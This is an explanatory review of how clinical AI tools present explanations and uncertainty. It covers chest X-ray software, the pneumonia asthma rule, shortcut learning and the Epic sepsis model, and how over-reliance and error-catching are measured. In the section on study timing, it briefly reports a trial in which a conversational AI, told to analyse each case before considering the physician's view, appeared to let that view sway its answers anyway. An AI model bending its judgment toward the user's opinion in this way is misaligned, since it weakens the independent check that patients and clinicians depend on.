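# Explanations and uncertainty displays in clinical AI decision support

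## How clinical AI tools present their output, and how catching an error is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for diagnosis or treatment. Many current tools use machine learning models, which developers train on large numbers of past images or patient records to produce answers for new patients. A model calculates its answer from a very large number of learned numerical weights, so a doctor cannot follow the calculation as they could a written rule. Many tools therefore show something beside the answer, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a list of influential factors, similar past cases, or a confidence score. One reason is safety, because a clinician who can see what an answer was based on, or how uncertain it was, should be more likely to notice a wrong one. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what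 the screen shows, and the evidence for it depends on how researchers count a caught error.

### From radiograph to screen

Basar, Seker and colleagues tested hChestXR, a commercial AI system for chest X-rays, on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria (*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, 2026). All the patients had also had a CT scan, which the researchers used to check the system's results. One patient was a 58-year-old woman with back and chest pain who was under surveillance for bladder cancer.

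The software analyses a frontal chest film once and gives a separate result for each of seven findings, including nodule or mass, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), fluid around the lung, and fracture. Each result is based on a score, and a finding is positive if its score is at or above the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.50. For a positive finding, the software draws one or more boxes on a copy of the image, adds a standard text, and sends both to the hospital's image viewer. On this woman's film, it boxed a consolidation in the right lung but did not mark a nodule visible in the left lung, and the CT confirmed both.

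The software leaves a finding unmarked whether it scored just below the threshold or close to zero, so clinicians cannot tell the two apart. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same product in a Turkish emergency department, where the scores ran from 1 to 100, and could not retrieve any score of 50 or below. The threshold also determines how many false alarms clinicians see. Among the positive nodule results that Basar and colleagues checked, 56.5% were false, and the software still missed 21 of 91 visible nodules. Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 21 but also produce more false alarms.

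Another widely studied product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, marks a finding once its score reaches about 15 out of 100. Each product's score has its own scale, so this threshold does not mean that Lunit marks findings more readily than the other product. A score of 15 means a 15% chance of disease only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports that at one hospital using the Lunit software, doctors scroll past the original image to reach the marked one, and a separate column of the viewer shows the highest score for each film. Radiologists can use that column to decide which films to read first, before opening any images.

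### What the display can contain

The simplest display shows only a label. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians saw only the predicted category for each eardrum image, with no number or overlay. A confidence score adds the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

For images, tools usually also show a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the picture most influenced the output, or a box or outline. These are easy to confuse. A box around a nodule is part of the answer, because it shows the radiologist where the software located its finding, whereas a heatmap on a model that only sorts whole images into "disease" and "no disease" is an attempt to explain the answer. Some products blur this distinction further. In Lunit's overlay, for example, the colours represent the confidence score, with red for high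 and blue for low.

Tools that work from patient records more often show feature attributions, which give each input, such as age or a blood test result, a number meant to show how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Example-based explanations may show the clinician similar past patients, typical examples of a diagnosis, or the patient's own image altered just enough to change the model's answer. Most of these displays are local explanations, which concern one output for one patient, while global explanations describe how the model works in general.

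Most research has focused on attribution. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, mostly heatmaps, eleven used examples, and two used displays of uncertainty.

The form of the display can change decisions even when the model's output stays the same. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, gave five trainee radiologists identical Lunit results on 249 chest films in three formats. The trainees found 68.2% of the abnormal films when the display showed an outline and a number, and 71.5% when it also showed a colour map, with little change in false alarms. The sample was small, with five trainees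 at one hospital.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. The trainees in Hong and colleagues' study under-relied on the software. On its own, it detected 84.6% of the abnormal films, far more than the trainees did when they could see its marks, so they must have dismissed many correct marks.

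One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, cites a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of mistake. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong prompt, and an omission error by missing a problem that the system also failed to flag. A radiologist who looked at the boxed consolidation on the woman's film, took the rest as clear and overlooked the nodule would have made an omission error. Explanations are hard to use against omission errors, because there is usually nothing to explain when the software reports nothing.

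Agreement with an AI's wrong answer does not prove that the AI caused the error. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest films without AI and later with it. On eight healthy patients whom the AI labelled "Abnormal", the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up CT 86.0% of the time in one AI condition. These were hard films, and the radiologists had made the same error 51.4% of the time without AI, so the advice accounts for roughly 35 percentage points. On four cancers that the AI labelled "Normal", the share missed rose from 2.7% without AI to 33.0% with it, so nearly all of that error came with the advice.

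Some researchers therefore want a stricter count of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. About half counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. A similar number looked at people's first opinions and checked whether they abandoned or kept a correct one. This stricter count is more informative about cause, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first opinion and the advice already agree.

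### What the main study designs can show

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without some form of help. The design works well for comparing displays, because every reader can see every image under every condition and the researchers know the right answers. However, it doesn't predict performance on a ward well. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that readers often get no patient history and that researchers often add diseased cases. Researchers make these choices to remove distractions and give the comparison more statistical power, but as a result, absolute error rates mean little outside the study.

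A vignette experiment does something similar with written cases, sometimes with images, under randomly assigned conditions. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to read 16 case histories with or without an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in only eight cases, so the researchers had many AI errors to examine. But the physicians had only a history and vital signs, and they could not ask the patient another question, which is a common way to catch a mistake.

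Studies can use advice from a real AI or simulate it. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, a radiologist on the team chose all 90 labels and made 12 of them wrong on purpose. Simulation lets researchers decide which errors clinicians meet, but it works only if participants believe the advice comes from an AI. The team had to exclude one of the six participating radiologists, who had doubted the cover story. If a person draws the box that serves as an explanation, the experiment can show how radiologists respond to it, but only an experiment with a real model can show whether the model's overlay looks odd enough to reveal its errors.

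The timing of the AI output also affects how clinicians respond to it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) split 19 veterinary radiologists into two groups to read 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI output together with the image and reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged. The other group recorded a provisional reading before seeing the output and reported 65%. After seeing it, they revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. Researchers can directly observe a clinician switching only if they ask for a first opinion, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. But asking changes the behaviour under study, so the results may not carry over to a product that shows its output at once. With conversational AI, the physician can also influence the system. In the trial that *From Tool to Teammate* describes, the system was instructed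 to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that this view influenced its answers anyway.

Only prospective studies with patients can measure what happens to those patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Such a trial tests the model, display and workflow together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Errors are also harder to identify in routine care. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in the brain, the experts who set the correct answers had seen the AI results, which could make the AI look better than it was.

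### Isolating the effect of the explanation

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who receive AI advice plus an explanation. If the second group does better, the improvement may come entirely from the advice. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, a study also needs a condition in which clinicians get the same advice without an explanation.

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment that included a condition with the AI's prediction but no explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole gain of six percentage points would have been attributed to "explainable AI". The heatmap added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and since the conditions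 came one after another, even that gain might reflect a further look at the scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends adding a condition that combines the prediction, an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.

Another control tests whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced the reasons for a suggested insulin dose with shuffled, faulty ones. If the faulty reasons reassure clinicians as much as the real ones, the explanation is not helping them judge the advice.

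### Why average accuracy can mislead

Even a well-controlled comparison can hide the thing of interest. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of cases in which its advice is wrong. The accuracy of clinicians who use it is then a weighted average:

**overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy when the AI is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong**

For a yes-or-no question, clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong is the share of AI errors they catch. Over-reliance is the share of errors they miss, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI answers they reject.

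Suppose an AI tool advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them, so its error rate, *e*, is 0.10. Clinicians first use the tool when it shows only a label, and then with a heatmap added.

| | Patients | Correct with label only | Correct with label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| AI wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 870 (87.0%) | 895 (89.5%) |

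The heatmap raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points, but clinicians now catch 40 of the AI's errors instead of 60. Reporting only the bottom row would hide that drop and make the heatmap look like a success. The heatmap makes clinicians more willing to agree with the AI, which raises accuracy on average because the AI is usually right. Patients may still be better off overall, depending on which errors go uncaught, but the heatmap weakens clinicians' check on AI errors.

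Fogliato and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. On the findings experts agree on most easily, radiologists who saw the AI output immediately were more accurate than those who did not when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With 19 readers, these differences could be due to chance, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Whether a display improves overall accuracy also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the invented example, the heatmap's advantage disappears at an error rate of 20%. At 50%, the rate in the vignette experiment with diagnosis lists, the heatmap would lower overall accuracy from 75% to 67.5%. A display that would raise average accuracy in a hospital can therefore lower it in an experiment with many planted errors. Such an experiment may also overstate the share of errors that clinicians would catch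 in practice, because *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people become more prone to automation bias as the automation gets more accurate. Studies should report accuracy separately for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong, but few do. Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 33 explicitly measured trust, and six explicitly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

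### Three views of what protects patients

One view is that explanations help clinicians catch errors, because a clinician who can inspect the basis of an answer can notice when that basis is bad. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that turned out to draw on whether a priest had visited. A second view emphasizes validation, which means testing a model's accuracy on patients it was not developed on, ideally from other hospitals. On this view, an accurate tool does not need to explain its answers at the bedside, and a plausible explanation may do harm by leading clinicians to trust a wrong answer. A third view is that the system should display its uncertainty and refer doubtful cases to a clinician without giving an AI answer.

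Much of the disagreement is about facts. Explanations can help only if they are faithful, meaning they reflect what the model actually computed, and if clinicians use them to catch errors and not just to feel surer. Referral has to do better than explanations, and it will not if the model is confident in its worst mistakes. Validation results have to hold where the tool is used. In Basar and colleagues' study, the same software at the same threshold detected between 58% and 83% of visible nodules, depending on which of the four hospitals used it.

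## The case for giving clinicians explanations

Supporters of explanations start from the fact that the doctor, not the software, is responsible for the decision. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) examined the question from technical, legal, medical and patient standpoints and concluded that omitting explanations from clinical decision support "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine". In their legal analysis, they argued that good performance is enough by itself only where nobody can provide an explanation.

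### Responsibility, consent and what the model cannot see

A doctor who follows bad advice, or overrules good advice, may have to defend that decision to the patient, to colleagues or in court. A score without an explanation gives the doctor little to justify the decision with.

Amann and colleagues also argue that patients are entitled to an explanation, because they cannot give informed consent to a process that nobody can describe to them. They compare the use of such a system with an MRI scan, where patients need to understand the core principles and the risks but not every detail. Doctors should at least be able to say what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A global explanation would meet this modest requirement.

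The case for local explanations rests more on the information a model leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score does not include how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know that it is missing. Doctors using a risk score have the same problem. They should adjust for something they know about a patient only if the score leaves it out, because otherwise they would count it twice.

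Amann and colleagues add that a local explanation can show which inputs mattered in an AI tool's prediction for a particular patient. An unusual pattern among those inputs may be a sign that the prediction is wrong. With a blood test, doctors know the general chemistry, but the laboratory does not explain individual results.

### The asthma rule

The best-supported argument is that inspecting a model can reveal faults that don't show up in its accuracy figures. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

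Neural networks were the most accurate models tested. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

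The project also tested a less accurate model made of if-then rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that used this rule to decide admissions would have kept similar patients from the care that lowered their risk.

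Accuracy tests on the project's records could not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care, so rating asthmatics as low-risk made the predictions more accurate. Testing at other hospitals would probably have missed it too, if those hospitals treated asthmatics the same way. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, says the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

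The researchers could delete the asthma rule. They inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the weight by hand.

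Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 patients from the project with a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

**log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)**

Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one input, such as age, that a doctor can inspect as a graph. Each *fᵢⱼ* shows the joint effect of two inputs. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. A fever above 41.5°C contributes at least +1.

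This model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are much harder to read. The asthma pattern turned up again, and the researchers could remove it by setting one term to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project had readable models too but had not recognised either problem, so someone still has to examine such models closely.

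### Hospital markers and other shortcuts

Image models can go wrong by learning shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest films from two institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new films from the two places combined, but 0.815 on films from Indiana, and 0.805 and 0.733 when the two original hospitals were tested separately. Much of the combined score probably came from distinguishing the hospitals, since ranking films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

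The researchers then trained a second network just to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of films from these two hospitals. Heatmaps of this network highlighted the corners of the image and the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right. The heatmaps show that the markers can identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used them.

An experiment with the training data gave stronger evidence. The team built training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their own films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The main evidence for the shortcut therefore came from outside testing and a controlled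 comparison, and the heatmaps supported it.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) relied more on explanations. Many developers of COVID-19 models had taken their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources, instead of signs of disease, to tell the films apart. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, with 408 positive films collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain.

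Heatmaps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative films. A marker typical of the positive films raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two image sources were positioned differently.

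Supporters of explanations can also cite the study against relying on outside testing alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on films from both sources. If either is also linked to COVID-19 at a new hospital, a model can pass the test there without using signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore called explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

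Better data can also prevent some of these faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Adding more data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

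### Who found the faults

Researchers and developers found all of these faults, and bedside clinicians had no chance to. The project never used its neural networks on patients, and Alex DeGrave described clinical use of the COVID-19 models as "rare or nonexistent" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

The researchers had advantages that a clinician lacks. They could inspect a whole model, compare hospitals, alter images and look at as many films as they liked. Joseph Janizek, who led the COVID-19 study with DeGrave, told the Allen School that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". A radiologist, who sees one film at a time, may take a coloured patch over a marker for a harmless smudge, because the problem becomes clear only when the patch recurs on hundreds of films.

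Clinicians may have a better chance of spotting a model's fault when the tool uses patient records. Many doctors would find it odd if a list of factors showed that asthma had lowered a patient's risk of death. But it takes experiments to find out whether they would notice this during a busy shift and then reject the advice. Even a doctor who did so would protect only that patient, while a developer who finds the fault can repair the model for everyone.

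The founding examples therefore support inspecting models before release much more strongly than they support showing explanations to clinicians. Developers seem to use explanations mainly for inspection. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. Amann and colleagues also recommend this use, and point out that developers can work with more complicated explanations than doctors or patients can.

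### Explaining an opaque model or building a readable one

Supporters also disagree about what counts as a good enough explanation. Amann and colleagues accept methods that explain an opaque model afterwards. They grant that explanations of a readable model are usually more accurate, but they think approximate explanations can still be useful, because modern neural networks outperform traditional methods on many tasks.

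Rudin thinks it is a mistake to rely on explanations of black-box models where the stakes are high. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong for some patients, and the user cannot tell which. Even when the two models agree on the answer, they may reach it from different inputs. Heatmaps also show only which parts of an image affected a network's output, not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph's heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its heatmap for "flute".

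Rudin would instead use models that people can read from the start, and disputes the common belief that this costs accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences performed about as well on data from one Florida county. The algorithm that produced the list looks for the rules that minimise:

**share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules**

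If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take a lot of computation, and deciding what "readable" means in a given field takes expert knowledge. Rudin accepts both burdens as smaller than the harm from a flawed model, and suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

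Caruana and colleagues' results on hospital records support Rudin. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their readable model matched the best opaque one, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784. But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully, so the researchers showed the six most important for each patient. In practice, a readable model of that size is a source of very faithful explanations of individual predictions.

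Simple models are harder to apply to images than to patient records, because a given pixel may show lung in one film and rib in the next, while a patient's age means the same thing in every record. To try a simple logistic regression, DeGrave and colleagues first had to run each film through a deep network to obtain 1,024 features, and the resulting model generalised no better. Zech and colleagues, whose network had almost seven million parameters, called the transparency that medical guidelines expect "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning".

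Rudin concedes that readability is much harder to define for images, but argues that developers can build some forms of it into a model without losing accuracy. One option for complex problems is a model that compares new cases with known ones. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply where no equally accurate readable model exists, and the hospital would then have to choose between an explanation produced afterwards and no explanation.

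### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want explanations, but fairly modest ones. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists, mainly in Thailand. The radiologists had all used AI for chest X-rays for four years. Neither group thought that radiologists needed to understand the algorithm. One AI expert said "they need to know why it flags something".

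The radiologists valued heatmaps and confidence levels most. They also wanted to know how accurate the tool was for each kind of finding and where it tended to fail. Several wanted to read the film before switching on the overlay. One warned that a tool with no access to the patient's history could be misleading about tuberculosis.

Explanations played a small part, however, in the clinicians' accounts of how they catch errors. They formed their own opinion, compared it with the AI's marks and looked again wherever the two differed. With experience they had learned which mistakes to expect, such as nipple shadows or ECG leads marked as disease. One radiologist said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy and might make me trust it more", which is a drawback when the AI is wrong.

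*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found the same demand in a survey of 33 respondents, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe call the respondents physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% specialised in radiology. Respondents rated how understandable each display was on a five-point scale. A box with a written report scored 4.18, while a heatmap alone scored 2.73, lower than no explanation at all (3.24). The Thai radiologists may have liked heatmaps better because they used them every day, in products designed to locate abnormalities.

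Wagner and Schlippe also showed respondents one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. They report that 50% trusted the false diagnoses but don't make clear whether this means half the people or half the answers. Heatmaps led to the most wrong diagnoses. Even with the box and report, the display respondents liked best, 32% of diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. One incorrect case per display is too few to rank the displays, because one difficult film could decide the result. Still, respondents overwhelmingly wanted explanations and often accepted wrong answers when explanations came with them, so clinicians' demand for explanations is poor evidence that explanations protect patients.

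## The case for validated accuracy without explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has been used as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both because the drugs helped patients, and people who put validation first think AI tools should meet the same standard. If a tool does better than the alternatives on the kind of patients it will serve, a hospital is justified in using it, even if no one can explain its answers.

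### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) builds on it with the example of paracetamol. People trust the drug because of the trials and regulators behind it, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

London adds that convincing explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because high-risk participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death. A plausible mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a treatment works, and a plausible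 reason for an AI tool's answer may also be weak evidence that the answer is right.

The argument also rests on the assumption that requiring explanations lowers accuracy, because the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. Whether it does depends on the data. On the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used, a readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones. On images, requiring a readable model could lower accuracy considerably.

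The comparison with drugs is the weakest step in the argument. Drugs usually have to pass randomised trials. However, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) note in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that American regulators had cleared most AI devices as equivalent to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. London's own standard is much stricter. It requires tests on several datasets, prospective trials against usual care, use only for the specific decisions tested, and regular audits afterwards. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore object to many of the tools hospitals already use.

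A pill also has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with the scanner, the laboratory and the way staff keep records. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a drug, because hospitals let only specialists operate one, and they have to know something about how it works and can fail. They add that drug trials have their own problems, such as unrepresentative patients and results that soon go out of date.

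London's treatment of the asthma rule shows how demanding validation must be for the argument to hold. In London's account, the pneumonia model correctly predicted that asthmatics were less likely to die under usual care. The mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different decision, who could safely go home. Testing that use properly would have required a trial in which the model helped choose who went home, and asthmatics might have died in it. The researchers found the fault by reading the rules, without putting anyone at risk. Cinà and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, which seems right for the period before release.

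### What a heatmap leaves the viewer to guess

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a narrower argument in 2021. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general but not decide whether to trust its output for a particular patient. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

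Heatmaps show the problem most clearly. Suppose a heatmap highlights the lower part of the right lung, where a radiologist sees consolidation. The radiologist will probably assume that the model responded to the consolidation, but the heatmap would look the same if the model had responded to the edge of a chest drain in the same place. The heatmap shows only which region influenced the model's output, and people tend to fill in a reason they already find sensible, so it can make a bad answer look well founded.

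This is a good argument against being reassured by a heatmap that highlights the right place, but it is less persuasive when the heatmap highlights the wrong place. If the heatmap highlights a metal marker outside the body, that location is a reason for doubt, however the model used the marker. Cinà and colleagues also point out that the argument applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, but if an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether those should matter.

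Ghassemi still sees a role for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This is consistent with how researchers found shortcuts in chest X-ray models, which was by comparing many films.

### When a second model supplies the reasons

Babic and colleagues share Rudin's objection to explanations that come from a second, simpler model imitating the first. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, looks at cases close to the patient's and finds the straight-line formula that best reproduces the original model's scores for them:

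**score near this patient ≈ b + Σ wⱼxⱼ**

Each *xⱼ* is an input, such as a blood test result, and the screen shows the weights *wⱼ* as the explanation. Suppose a model gives a high risk of death to patients whose potassium is either very low or very high. For a patient with low potassium, the fitted line slopes down, so more potassium appears to reduce the risk. For a patient with high potassium, it slopes up. Each line is roughly accurate near its own patient and wrong further away.

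Babic and colleagues conclude that the reasons drawn from the second model may not be the reasons for the first model's output, and that clinicians get "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the tool works. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that approximate reasons may mislead investigators about the cause of an accident.

Such explanations may still be useful. If the line fits well, a doctor who learns that higher potassium would have lowered this patient's score has learned something true about the model, even without knowing how it calculated the score. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring rely on this kind of functional understanding in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They accept that these explanations do not reproduce the model's exact reasoning, but argue that they can still make clinicians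 working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy. The argument is much weaker if trivial changes in the input change the explanation, because the doctor then cannot rely even on the local description.

As an alternative, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds, which is close to an explanation. This uses the original model directly, so it avoids the problem of a second model. They also make an exception for rationing. If a tool determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that everyone can understand, because patients are owed a fair procedure as well as a good prediction.

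### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis.

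Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap in accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis when it developed the model, rather than to a miscalculation. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded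 scores produced after a clinician had acted.

Both sides can use this case. Independent testing revealed the model's poor performance without the help of explanations. The model was also a form of logistic regression, the same readable type that the pneumonia researchers chose, but its simple structure did not make it accurate. On the other hand, its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" at the top of a list of factors might have realised that the alert only reflected a colleague's suspicion, which an AUC cannot show for an individual patient.

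The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals and was lower at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### What later tests found about its successor

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the original, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better on every measure at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. London's supporters could cite this as a harder-to-read model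 beating a simpler one, but Epic had also addressed problems with the original's design, and all four systems had tuned the new version to their own patients.

The model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had no usable score before onset, because the model needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first hour. Catching 60% of the remaining cases there would mean catching about 42% of all cases.

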